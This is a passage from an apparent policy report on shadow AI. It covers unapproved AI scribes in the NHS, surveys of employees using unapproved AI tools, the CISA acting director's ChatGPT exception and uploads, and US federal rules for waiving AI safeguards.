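Some of the same causes probably help to explain why clinicians use unapproved AI, such as AI scribes, which record a consultation and turn it into a draft note or letter. Clinicians have to check a scribe's drafts because the software can make things up, whereas barcode scanning software checks the nurse.

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, promoted AI scribes in the spring of 2025 as a way to save doctors time. It issued its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025) on 27 April. On 9 June, it wrote to doctors to warn them that unapproved scribes could harm patients and that products which did not comply with its standards were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to Sky News (2025). HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* reports that NHS bodies had to "pause, reject or stop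 engagement" with suppliers that did not comply.

According to SSLMCs, which represents local committees of family doctors, a scribe that summarises consultations must be at least a Class 1 medical device to comply. The organisation must also assess the risks to patients and their data before using it.

"Widely" is vague, and not all of this was shadow AI. Suppliers were approaching NHS organisations directly, so some managers may have approved a product that broke the national standards. Their doctors would then have had local permission to use a product that NHS England prohibited.

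Of the causes of barcode workarounds, lack of time most clearly recurs with AI scribes. Koppel's team linked slow or difficult scanning procedures to 14 of their 15 workarounds, and scribes appeal to doctors because writing notes takes so long. Uncertainty about the rules probably recurs as well. Some nurses did not know their hospital's drug policies, and British Medical Association officials wanted the NHS to help doctors choose safe scribes, according to Pharmacy Business' *NHS warns doctors against use of unapproved AI software*. Doctors were urged to use scribes in April and warned about them in June, which would not have made the rules clearer. Overreliance is a plausible third cause, since a doctor who trusts the scribe may sign its note without reading it, just as some nurses stopped reading labels.

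People use unapproved AI scribes because they work, or appear to. Broken equipment, which explains many barcode overrides, does not seem to be a factor. Unapproved scribes may also be harder to trace than barcode overrides, which are logged, because a doctor who pastes in a note from a private app may leave no record that software wrote it.

Koppel and his colleagues recommended making it easier to follow a policy than to work around it, and NHS England has since moved in that direction. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* records that a national registry of suppliers became available in January 2026, although it relies on self-certification. In July the medicines and medical devices regulator issued guidance on which scribes count as medical devices, and NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) alerted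 hospitals to it. But NHS England does not intend its own guidance for people who use scribes without their organisation's supervision, so it offers little to a doctor who already has one on a private phone.

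## Employees who use unapproved AI tools

A doctor who uses an AI scribe on a private phone is one of many people who use AI for work without their employer's approval. Survey estimates range from about a fifth of employees to nearly three-quarters. Many of these unapproved users say their manager knows.

### What the surveys asked

The largest survey is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and fieldwork began in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Among employees who use AI, 44% said they had used it at work in ways that broke policies or guidelines, though this includes 13% who had done so "rarely". In the same group, 61% said they had avoided revealing that they used AI at work, and 56% said they had used it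 there without knowing whether they were allowed to.

Neither the 44% nor the 61% measures shadow AI. The 44% includes employees who paste customer data into an approved chatbot against the rules, but not those who use a private chatbot at a firm with no AI policy. The 61% includes people who hid AI use that their employer allowed. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* suggests that some people might do this because they think of AI as cheating or don't want to seem lazy or less capable.

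Other surveys covered unapproved tools more directly. The polling firm Censuswide surveyed 2,003 UK employees in October 2025, as reported in Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*. Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 1,003 employed American adults in August 2025, according to MarketingProfs. Lenovo surveyed 6,000 full-time employees of large organisations for a 2026 report, summarised in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. Milburn (2026), in *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace*, describes a survey of 2,000 people by BlackFog, a security company.

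| Survey | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | AI users who had ever broken AI policies or guidelines | 44% |
| | Those who did so sometimes or more often | 31% |
| Microsoft | Employees who had ever used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71% |
| | Those who did so every week | 51% |
| Cybernews | Employees who use AI tools their employer has not approved | 59% |
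| Lenovo | Employees who use AI outside the IT department's influence and governance | Between a fifth and a third |
| BlackFog | People who use free versions of AI tools their company has approved | 34% |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because some count people who used unapproved tools once together with people who use them every week. Microsoft's figure is 20 percentage points lower when it covers only weekly use. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cited the higher figure in September 2026 as a sign that shadow AI was widespread, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

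A tool can also be unapproved without being forbidden. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that only 10% of employees in the Cybernews survey said their company strictly prohibited shadow AI. Another 23% said there was no official policy, 16% did not know whether there was one, and 16% said their company actively encouraged such use. Since 59% used unapproved tools, more than four in five of these users must work somewhere that, as far as they know, does not strictly prohibit such tools. An employee who opens a chatbot at a company with no rule about AI is not breaking a rule, so a survey that counts this as shadow AI partly measures how slowly employers write policies.

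The BlackFog figure concerns cases where an employee uses the free version of a chatbot, even though the company has approved the chatbot and paid for a version with its own data protections. Some respondents would call this use approved and others would not.

Headlines make these measures even harder to tell apart. Lichtenberg's *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (2025) reports an MIT finding that workers at more than 90% of companies use personal chatbot accounts. This is a share of companies, so it could be true even if only a few people at each one used them. Nasstar's *Shadow AI triples in a year* reports that 45% of employees use unapproved tools, but the figure, from the telecoms company Verizon, is for regular use of any AI tools on work devices.

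Most sponsors also have a commercial interest in the results. Microsoft, for example, sells enterprise AI, and its announcement concludes that "only enterprise-grade AI" offers both what employees want and the security that employers need. Such sponsors have a reason to ask a broad question and publicise the biggest number. But commercial interest does not fully explain the differences between estimates, because Lenovo also sells to companies that worry about unmanaged AI, and its estimate is the lowest.

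Employees' reluctance to admit breaking rules, by contrast, lowers the survey figures. The University of Melbourne and KPMG warn that their survey, though anonymous, may understate misuse because people prefer to give respectable answers. Given these uncertainties, a reasonable guess is that between a fifth and a half of employees regularly use AI that their employer has not approved, often where no rule forbids it.

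### What computer records add

Usage records don't depend on people's honesty, but they seldom show whether anyone gave permission. Zscaler, a cloud security company, logged 115 billion transactions with ChatGPT, according to Professional Security. The total doesn't show how many people were involved or how many had their employer's approval.

Measurements of individual computers are more informative. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 software developers' machines. About half of the developers had installed at least one MCP server, a program that connects an AI system to other software or data, and the vendor found that some of these servers were missing from the company's central inventory. The vendor estimates that security teams see about a third of the AI in their organisation. Developers are unusually keen users of AI, so the share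 of people who install MCP servers may be quite different in an accounts department.

Between December 2025 and April 2026, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 executives and managers at 27 Australian organisations that run communications, energy or water services for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026). All but one of the organisations reported shadow AI. One had found in its logs "a huge volume of documents being uploaded into ChatGPT", and another's data-loss software had raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. One interviewee guessed that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used unapproved tools. The monitoring software that interviewees described mostly covers their organisations' networks and devices, and several worried about what staff did on their personal phones.

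### Managers who know

In the Cybernews survey, 57% of respondents who used unapproved tools said their direct manager knew about it and supported it. Those with a supportive manager made up about a third of everyone surveyed. Where the employer requires approval, this support is a tacit exception that the people who wrote the rule may never hear about.

Suppose a sales manager sees an employee drafting offers with a private chatbot and says that it looks useful. The employee reasonably believes that this is allowed, but nobody has written down which tool the permission covers, which customer data may go into it, or when it ends. The IT department still believes that staff use only the approved list. If the manager changes jobs a year later, the new manager inherits a team habit and may never learn that anyone once decided to allow it. The habit has then become an unowned exception, and faster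 than a NASA waiver could, because there was never a document to look up.

The sales manager probably also lacked the authority to grant it. A team leader can decide how the team spends its time, but the whole company bears the risk to its customers' data. FinTech Global's *Managers turn blind eye to unapproved AI use* quotes Cybernews researcher Mantas Sabeckis as saying that quiet approval encourages employees while their companies lose oversight of what they share.

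The 57% figure calls for some caution because it comes from employees, who have a reason to say that their boss agreed and may mistake silence for support. It also includes people at companies without an AI policy, where a manager's approval is not an exception to a rule and may be the only decision anyone has made.

In the Australian interviews, some managers said that executives' enthusiasm for AI had implicitly given staff permission to experiment. Others tolerated public chatbots as a stopgap. "We'll probably block it after we've given them a corporate-sanctioned version," one said. That exception is meant to end but has no end date, so it will last until the organization buys the replacement.

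Managers may also hesitate to enforce a rule that they break themselves. In the Cybernews survey, 93% of executives and senior managers used unapproved tools, compared with 73% of managers and 62% of professionals, according to TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work*. The 93% figure is uncertain because executives were a small part of the sample of 1,003. In a TrustedTech survey, 65% of decision-makers used shadow AI, compared with 31% of the employees below them (Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*). The line between approved and unapproved use is also less clear for senior people, because some can approve their own tools or get formal permission that their staff lack, as the head of the US cyber agency did for ChatGPT.

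### Why employees do it, and whether approved tools help

In Microsoft's survey, convenience was a more common reason for using unapproved AI tools than a lack of alternatives. 41% of respondents said the tools were what they were used to in their private lives, while 28% said their company did not provide an approved option. KPMG adds that unofficial tools are often faster and less restrictive than official ones. Anxiety is also a factor, as 48% of employees in the Melbourne study worried about being left behind if they did not use AI at work.

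The Australian interviewees described causes that are harder to fix. At one organisation, the approved tools could not handle the data that staff had, so they looked for their own solution. Several companies set their budgets in cycles of four or five years. A product like ChatGPT can be released and become a habit well within one cycle, and an employee facing a deadline can pay for a subscription in a few minutes.

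Many of the 27 organisations had supplied an approved AI tool, most often Microsoft Copilot, but Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that approved tools existed alongside unapproved ones and did not fully replace them. One interviewee gave the reason for supplying one: "By giving people a common tool, they'll use shadow AI less." At one organisation, staff were already using ChatGPT when the policy arrived, and "the inertia of that has continued".

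In the Cybernews survey, 52% of respondents said their employer provided approved AI tools and 59% used unapproved ones, so at least 11% had an approved tool and used an unapproved one anyway. The true overlap is probably larger. Only 33% said the approved tools fully met their needs. An approved chatbot is a poor substitute if it cannot open the spreadsheets employees work with.

None of these studies followed the same workforce before and after it received an approved tool, so the size of the effect is unknown. A company could measure it fairly easily by checking how much its network traffic to public chatbots changed in the months after the tool arrived, although staff who switched to their phones would wrongly appear to have stopped using public chatbots.

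The evidence that bans on generative AI are ineffective is weaker than it first appears. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 67% of employees whose organisation had banned generative AI reported using AI in ways that broke the rules, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. They infer that outright bans may be ineffective. But employees can hardly break a policy that does not exist, and almost any use of generative AI breaks a ban, so some of this gap would appear even if employees used AI in the same way under all three conditions. Some organisations may also have introduced a ban because their staff were already misusing AI.

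Only one of the 27 organisations, based in Australia, reported no shadow AI. It had blocked unapproved AI tools soon after ChatGPT became popular. Other interviewees thought that bans move people to personal devices, where, as one put it, "we can't see it at all". The Australian organisation might have stopped the practice or just lost sight of it, and its network activity would look the same either way.

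### What fails when nobody knows about a tool

If an engineer at a water company uses a private chatbot at home to summarise inspection reports, then pastes the summary into a maintenance plan, four parts of the company's oversight stop working.

A company's inventory lists the AI systems it knows it has. If a chatbot isn't on the list, nobody assesses its supplier, limits the data that goes into it, or can order people to stop using it. The EU AI Act requires organisations to suspend a high-risk system that presents a risk, but they can't suspend a system they don't know about. Inventories can also be wrong about approved products. Interviewees complained to Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that suppliers switched on AI features in software the company already used, sometimes mentioning it only in small print. At one organisation, staff built their own AI systems for searching documents, and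 managers found out only when the builders wanted to share them.

Technical detection helps only partly. Canale and Soulis built a program that looks for AI agents, which are AI systems that act by themselves, on Windows computers. In a test on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, it detected every agent in most runs. In a separate test, it detected an agent that ran intermittently in only about one in three scans. The program could entirely miss agents that start and finish quickly, and it does not scan employees' phones.

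Logging fails because the engineer's questions and the chatbot's answers are stored in a private account, which the company cannot search and the engineer keeps after leaving. One Australian interviewee described an employee pasting in customer data and ending up with "customers sitting in your history". If the engineer had used a work laptop, a network log might have shown a connection to ChatGPT, but not necessarily what it was for.

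Colleagues may still review the maintenance plan, but as the engineer's own work. A colleague who knows that a chatbot wrote the summary can check it against the inspection reports for invented findings, while one who doesn't know would more likely assume that the engineer had read the reports. In the Melbourne study, 66% of employees who use AI had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. These figures include approved tools, so they do not show that unapproved ones are less accurate. But when people hide their use of AI, the next reader has no reason to do the checks they skipped.

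Incident response, the last of the four, depends on the other three. If a pump fails after the company followed the plan, investigators will want to know where the wrong figure came from, and if inspection data turns up in public, they will want to know what else left the company. Thomson Reuters makes the same point about government agencies, where shadow AI makes it harder to establish afterwards who did what and why. Canale and Soulis recount that Samsung banned generative AI for its staff in 2023 only after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

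None of the 27 Australian organisations reported a serious incident, and several interviewees called the risk minimal. They said that few people could reach the most sensitive systems and that staff mainly used chatbots for emails, reports and research. For that kind of work they may well be right. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues are more worried, arguing that each harmless breach makes the next seem normal, which is close to Vaughan's account of NASA. One organisation said it had not yet seen enough risk to justify a ban. But an organisation without logs would also miss many of the harms, such as a bad figure in a plan that nobody traced back to a chatbot.

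### What IBM's breach reports show about cost

Most claims about the financial cost of shadow AI come from IBM's annual study of data breaches. The latest edition, published in July 2026, covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute did the research, and ComplexDiscovery points out that IBM paid for it and sells security products that the findings favour.

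Shadow AI played a part in 43% of security incidents, more than double the previous year's share, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Breaches that involved it cost $5.39 million on average, up from $4.63 million a year earlier (Few-Wiegratz, *Shadow AI Data Breach Cost 2026*, 2026). That is about $400,000 more than the $4.99 million average for all breaches reported in IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Much of the year-over-year increase in shadow AI breach costs followed a general trend, since those costs rose about 16% while the average for all breaches rose about 12%.

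People still often quote a higher figure from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, which found that breaches cost $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of shadow AI than at those with little or none. *Journal of Accountancy* describes the figure as the extra cost of a breach caused by shadow AI instead of approved AI, which is a different comparison. Comparing shadow AI breaches with all breaches that year gives a much smaller premium, about $190,000 above the overall average of $4.44 million.

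The rise from 20% to 43% may overstate the real change. In the 2025 edition, 20% was the share of organisations that had suffered a breach because of shadow AI, while reports on the 2026 edition describe 43% as a share of incidents. If IBM changed what it counted, the two percentages are not directly comparable. Companies may also have looked harder for shadow AI after a year of warnings about it.

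IBM's data cannot show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely, because every organisation in the study had already had one. The averages also do not establish that shadow AI caused the extra cost, because a company that does not know which chatbots its staff use may also be slow to install security updates. IBM's figures also exclude harm that occurs without a breach, such as harm from an invented fact in a hospital letter or maintenance plan.

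The reports are more useful for showing how little these organisations were checking. In 2026, 68% had no finished AI governance policy, up from 63%. Among those that enforced AI governance, the share that required the IT department's approval before anyone deployed an AI tool fell from 45% to 38%, according to Few-Wiegratz. In the 2025 edition, 34% of the organisations with a policy regularly audited for unapproved AI, or about one in eight of all the organisations IBM studied. An organisation that does not audit cannot find out that its managers have been making exceptions.

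### Reducing shadow AI without trying to eliminate it

In its September 2026 post, the NCSC advised organisations to reduce shadow AI but not to expect to eliminate it. David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, said that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". The agency recommends clear limits on use and a culture in which staff can discuss security problems openly. In passages quoted in ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, it asks employers to find out why people use unapproved tools and then offer secure alternatives. The NCSC also says it does not want individuals to stop using AI. The article calls this a crackdown, but the passages it quotes are milder than that. Simon B (2023), a researcher at the NCSC, gave much the same advice about unapproved software in general.

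This seems a sensible response to the evidence on motives, and most of the Australian organisations had also come to prefer monitoring and conversation to blocking. A promise not to punish staff may encourage those who fear punishment to speak up, but it does little for those who hide their AI use to avoid looking lazy.

When an employee admits to using a private chatbot, somebody must still approve it, replace it or stop it. A sympathetic manager who lets the use continue without making that decision has created another tacit exception. Few-Wiegratz recommends a register that gives every AI tool in use a named owner, including unapproved ones. The advice appears on the website of SureCloud, which sells software for keeping such registers, but it does address this problem. At least one of the Australian organisations already had a formal process for exceptions, in which, an interviewee explained,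 people have to "accept the risk".

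## The US cyber agency chief's permission to use ChatGPT

A formal process for exceptions is harder to run when the person asking for one leads the organisation. In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT at work, although the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) blocked it for most of its employees. He was then acting director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends federal networks and critical infrastructure against hackers. On 27 January 2026, Politico reported that he had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to ChatGPT and set off automated security warnings.

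### The rule he was exempt from

Before DHS blocked commercial chatbots, it had begun in 2023 to let employees use them with publicly available information only, according to *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (Boyce, 2024). Boyce, who directed the department's AI Corps, was announcing DHSChat, an in-house alternative that the department opened to about 19,000 headquarters employees and to pilot users in ten of its agencies.

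By June 2025, DHS had banned use of the commercial tools for work. Murray (2025) reported in *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* that the Coast Guard, which is part of DHS, told its members to stop using them immediately and cancel any subscriptions. Members could use DHSChat instead, including for material marked "for official use only", a label for information that is sensitive but not classified.

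DHSChat keeps what users enter inside federal networks, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026), while OpenAI receives what users enter into the public version of ChatGPT and may use it to improve answers for other users.

The department therefore already had a chatbot for the kind of document that Gottumukkala reportedly gave to ChatGPT. News reports do not say why he wanted to use ChatGPT or whether he had access to DHSChat at the time.

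### Two accounts of the same summer

Three DHS officials told Politico that Gottumukkala personally asked for access to ChatGPT soon after he arrived at CISA in May 2025. He asked the agency's Office of the Chief Information Officer, according to Mediaite's *Trump's Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT*. The officials said security sensors detected his uploads in August, and one of the officials recalled several alerts in the first week of that month. None of the documents was classified. One official said he had "forced CISA's hand" to get the tool and then abused it.

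CISA's public affairs director, Marci McCarthy, gave a milder account to Hansen, a reporter at the technology news site MeriTalk. She said the agency's chief "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place" and that his use was "short-term and limited". She added that he last used ChatGPT in mid-July, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. CISA still blocked the tool for anyone without an exception.

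Both sides agree that he had permission to use ChatGPT but disagree about when he stopped. The published parts of McCarthy's statement do not address whether he uploaded marked documents.

Both dates could be correct if the sensors, or the people reading their output, took at least two weeks to flag uploads from July. Otherwise, either the officials misdated the alerts or CISA is wrong about when he last used the tool. Using it in August would not necessarily have broken the terms of the exception, because CISA has not said when his permission ended.

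Later retellings have blurred this disagreement. Freestone (2026), in *CISA's ChatGPT Incident Exposes a Bigger AI Governance Problem*, merges the two accounts by dating the uploads from mid-July to early August. Freestone also reports at least four documents, but links to a senator's letter that gives no number.

### The review, the senator's questions and the reassignment

When sensitive but unclassified information gets out, DHS policy requires an investigation into the cause and effect. Officials then decide on any discipline, which can range from retraining to the loss of a security clearance. In this case, the department's acting general counsel and its chief information officer helped assess the harm, according to the officials who spoke to Politico. Gottumukkala reviewed his uploads with senior DHS officials. He also met CISA's chief information officer, Bob Costello, and its chief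 counsel to discuss how to handle such documents.

When the story broke, it was unclear what the review had concluded, and Freestone's September 2026 summary of the incident still gave no findings.

Gottumukkala testified to the House Homeland Security Committee six days before Politico's report. Members asked about staff cuts, a polygraph test he had reportedly failed, and attempts to reassign the chief information officer, according to Government Executive's *Democrats press CISA's acting chief over major staffing cuts* (2026). The public did not yet know about the uploads, which had happened about six months earlier.

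On 5 February, Senator Charles Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent Gottumukkala eight questions. Grassley asked whether the reporting was accurate, why Gottumukkala had sought permission to use ChatGPT, and how his actual use compared with the "short-term and limited" use he was supposed to make of it. Grassley requested the approval records, any guidance Gottumukkala had received, every uploaded document and an unredacted copy of the review. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files, and whether Gottumukkala was still using ChatGPT for government business. Public Citizen's *CISA Leadership's ChatGPT Security Lapse Demands Public Hearing* called for Congress to hold a public hearing.

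Grassley set a deadline of 19 February for a reply. A week after it passed, DHS moved Gottumukkala to its headquarters as director of strategic implementation. News reports of the move do not mention a reply to Grassley. Nick Andersen, who led CISA's cybersecurity division, became acting director. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) quotes a senior DHS official saying that Gottumukkala had done "a remarkable job in a thankless task".

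DHS did not describe the move as a penalty for the uploads, and he had faced several other controversies, so it should not be treated as one. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA acting director moved to new DHS role* (2026) lists the polygraph and the dispute over Costello alongside ChatGPT. CISA had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director when President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*).

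### What the public knows about the exception

Official statements and news reports reveal who held the exception but very little about its terms.

| Part of the exception | What has come out | What the published accounts leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The acting director, CISA's highest-ranking political official, and "some employees" | How many others, and who |
| Approval | He asked the chief information officer's office | Who agreed, and who accepted the risk |
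| Reason | None | Why ChatGPT and not DHSChat |
| Scope | "Limited" | Which tasks and documents it covered |
| End date | "Temporary" and "short-term" | Any date |
| Monitoring | Sensors raised alerts, and CISA mentions "DHS controls" | What the controls were, and who had to act on an alert |

DHS has required much stricter paperwork than this for other exceptions to its security rules. Under a DHS (2011) directive, an agency that temporarily could not comply with a security rule had to request a waiver. The request had to include an operational reason, an acceptance of the risk, measures to reduce it and a plan for returning to compliance. The agency's chief information security officer had to approve the request before the department's chief information security officer made the decision. Waivers normally lasted six months at most, and the agency had to report every one it received.

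Customs and Border Protection, another DHS agency, turned these rules into its *Waivers And Exceptions Request Form*. The form asks staff to copy out the rule they want relief from and describe how the rule affects their mission. It has a separate box for a second waiver, so anyone renewing a waiver will notice that the first has expired.

It is unclear whether the 2011 directive or a successor applied to Gottumukkala. The directive was meant for computer systems that could not meet a requirement, like the waivers that agencies now grant for whole systems under federal AI policy, and a senior official who wants a chatbot is a different case. But if CISA used anything like this procedure, a completed form should exist, and its page or two would answer several of Grassley's questions. If none exists, "short-term and limited" may describe how CISA saw the exception afterwards rather than terms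 anyone set in advance.

Other employees' exceptions may have outlasted Gottumukkala's. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Costello, whose office had received Gottumukkala's request, lost the post of chief information officer the same day Gottumukkala left. Unless somebody recorded when the remaining permissions end, their successors would have to find those permissions in the network settings.

### Policing an exception held by the boss

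Taking responsibility for this exception would have required CISA's chief information officer to monitor the head of the agency and, if necessary, withdraw the permission. Refusing the request would have been awkward, but questioning individual uploads would have been harder, because a subordinate would have had to suggest that the director could not recognise a sensitive document.

Subordinates at CISA also had reasons to be careful about challenging the director. At least six career employees went on leave in the summer of 2025 after the polygraph test, which DHS called "unsanctioned". In his House testimony, Gottumukkala rejected the premise that he had failed it. He later tried to remove Costello, but other political appointees stopped him, according to TechRepublic. Cybersecurity Dive reports that he succeeded on 26 February, hours before his own removal. Neither outlet links these efforts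 to ChatGPT, and the two men had clashed before. Still, staff could see that Gottumukkala was willing to use his power over their jobs.

An agency's director can fairly claim to make some of these decisions, since somebody must accept risks on the agency's behalf, as managers do at NASA, and the director is usually the natural person to do it. But Gottumukkala would have been accepting a risk to the agency for his own convenience, so he would have had little reason to examine closely whether the risk was justified.

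Moving the decision outside the agency would help. The 2011 directive gave the final decision to the department's chief information security officer, who did not work for any agency head. However, it also required an agency's head to approve any waiver that would last more than 12 months in total. That is a sensible extra check on other staff, but it doesn't constrain the head, who would be approving their own exception.

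Two officials said that the review prompted by the alerts reached DHS, where the general counsel and the chief information officer did not report to Gottumukkala. This was probably the best part of the oversight in this case, but it began only after the uploads, and nobody outside CISA is known to have looked at the exception before then.

Gottumukkala also deserves some credit for asking permission, unlike the many executives who use AI tools without approval. If he had photographed the documents with a private phone and used a personal account, CISA's sensors would probably have recorded nothing. That is an argument for granting some exceptions to senior people and monitoring them well.

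### Whether the alerts were enough

On a favourable reading, the system worked. CISA kept ChatGPT blocked by default and made a limited exception for its chief, and its sensors detected the marked documents he uploaded. Senior officials then reviewed the harm and spoke to him about it, even though he ran the agency. No published account identifies any damage from the uploads. Without the exception, CISA would have learned less about whether its sensors worked.

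The less favourable reading is that the alerts came after the documents had already left, and an alert cannot bring a document back from OpenAI's servers. DHS could ask the company to delete the files, and Grassley asked whether anyone had tried, but the department would then depend on the company's cooperation. An alert can still help to limit the harm and hold someone responsible.

The timing strengthens this reading. If the officials are right that several alerts came within a week, each might mark a new upload, which would mean the first alert did not stop later uploads. The alerts could also all have come from a single session. If CISA is right that its director stopped using ChatGPT in mid-July and the officials are right that the alerts came in August, the agency's monitoring took weeks to detect the uploads.

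The exception removed a preventive safeguard, the block on ChatGPT, for the person with perhaps the widest access to the agency's documents. DHS could have kept most of the protection by letting him type questions into ChatGPT while software rejected any file marked "for official use only", or by limiting him to public information, as its rule for all employees had done until 2025. The second option relies on the user's judgement, so it would also have needed the software.

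McCarthy's phrase "DHS controls in place" may refer to a filter of this kind. But if Politico's sources are right about the uploads, the controls either lacked such a filter or did not stop the files. Freestone concludes more generally that approving a tool is different from governing everything someone does with it. Here CISA could have governed the riskiest action with a fairly simple filter, because the documents carried a label that software can read.

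The favourable reading is more convincing about accountability than about protection, because officials inside DHS did question a powerful colleague. But even the case for accountability is incomplete. Congress and the public learned of the uploads from anonymous officials about six months later, and without the review's findings they cannot judge whether DHS treated its cyber chief as it would have treated a junior employee who uploaded the same files.

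## Waivers and reclassification of AI in US federal agencies

The ChatGPT exceptions at CISA covered a few people and one tool. Federal agencies can also waive safeguards for whole AI systems, under rules set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. Those rules make a waiver fairly hard to justify, and agencies seem to have granted very few. But agencies have also left more than a hundred uses of AI outside the safeguards by finding that the safeguards do not apply to them.

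### What the safeguards are

In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo known as M-25-21, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies to adopt AI faster but to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" uses. The memorandum kept many of the safeguards that the Biden administration had introduced a year earlier.

A use of AI counts as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for an agency decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's safety or rights. The memo lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, face recognition by law enforcement, decisions on benefits and the screening of job applicants. An agency can overturn the presumption for a particular use. The classification applies to uses rather than products, so the same chatbot could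 be high-impact when it ranks job applicants but not when it drafts meeting notes.

An agency must follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use of AI. Before deployment, it must test the system and write an impact assessment, which covers the system's purpose, data and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. The agency must also monitor the system for harm, train its operators, arrange suitable human oversight, let affected people appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback from users and the public.

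Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to bring their high-impact uses into compliance, and had to "safely discontinue" any that did not comply. The memo specifies no penalty for an agency that continues a non-compliant use. These duties do not apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI in national security systems.

### How a waiver works

Every agency must have a chief AI officer, a senior official who can waive one or more of the required practices, but only for a specific application or component. This rule would not allow waivers like NASA's fleet waivers, which can cover every rocket of one model.

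The officer can waive a requirement only on one of two grounds. The first is that following it would increase the overall risks to safety or rights. For example, someone might drown if an agency switched off a tool that spots people in the sea because nobody had independently reviewed its impact assessment. The second is that following the requirement would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency could interpret this ground broadly, because the memo defines neither "unacceptable" nor "critical".

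The officer must put the decision in writing and base it on a risk assessment of that system in its particular setting. Nobody else may make the decision. This is stricter than the memo's general approach of letting officials accept risks at the "lowest appropriate level".

The officer must certify every year that each waiver is still valid, and reassess it if the conditions or context of use change significantly. The officer can revoke a waiver at any time. The agency must report each grant or revocation to OMB within 30 days, with the scope, justification and evidence. It must also publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it, or state publicly that it has none. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* requires agencies to publish some waiver data even for systems they keep out of their public lists, namely how many uses have a waiver and how many requirements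 are waived for each.

A waiver under these rules almost fully has an owner, because a senior official must justify it, revisit it and decide when to end it. But the yearly certification is weaker than an expiry date, since the memo has no provision for a waiver to lapse if the officer forgets to certify it. The memo also does not limit renewals or require a compensating control. OMB receives a report but does not have to approve anything.

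Chief AI officers also have a conflict of interest. Vought expects them to "champion their agency's AI goals", but they also decide when a safeguard is too much of an obstacle. The Columbia investigators proposed an independent authority for NASA's waivers to avoid this conflict.

### Easier ways out

An agency needs much less paperwork to find that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact than to issue a waiver. An "appropriate agency official" notifies the chief AI officer in writing, and the officer may later overrule the finding but does not have to approve it. At the Department of Homeland Security, the chief AI officer reviews each use, according to the glossary accompanying a public copy of the department's inventory. The agency must publish a summary and a justification, as it must for a waiver. But the official does not have to assess the risk of going without the safeguards,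 and nobody has to certify the finding again a year later.

A finding that a use is not high-impact also exempts it from all seven practices, while a waiver lifts only the practices it names.

Agencies skip even this step for some uses. The memo's list covers AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision in one of the 15 categories, so an official can argue that it doesn't cover a tool that only supports a decision. *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'*, a report by the government technology news site FedScoop, gives a possible example from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The department plans to use AI to read essays from applicants for nursing scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring". In 2024 it put this tool in the Biden administration's equivalent of the high-impact category, but a year later it listed the tool as neither high-impact nor presumed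 to be.

Pilot programmes are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt in and out when possible, and the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable. The memo sets no maximum duration for a pilot.

An agency can also retire a system, which is the memo's intended outcome for a high-impact use that doesn't comply. Unlike the other routes, retirement ends the risk by ending the use.

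| Way out | What the agency must write | Who decides | What the public should see | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | A risk assessment and a finding that one of two grounds applies | The chief AI officer in person | A summary with reasons | Every year and after significant changes |
| Finding that a use is not high-impact | A notice to the chief AI officer | An "appropriate" official | A summary with reasons | None required, but the chief AI officer may reopen it |
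| Pilot | A certification | The chief AI officer | "Pilot" in the inventory | No fixed date, but the pilot must be of limited duration |
| Retirement | No justification | Not specified | "Retired" in one more inventory | None needed |

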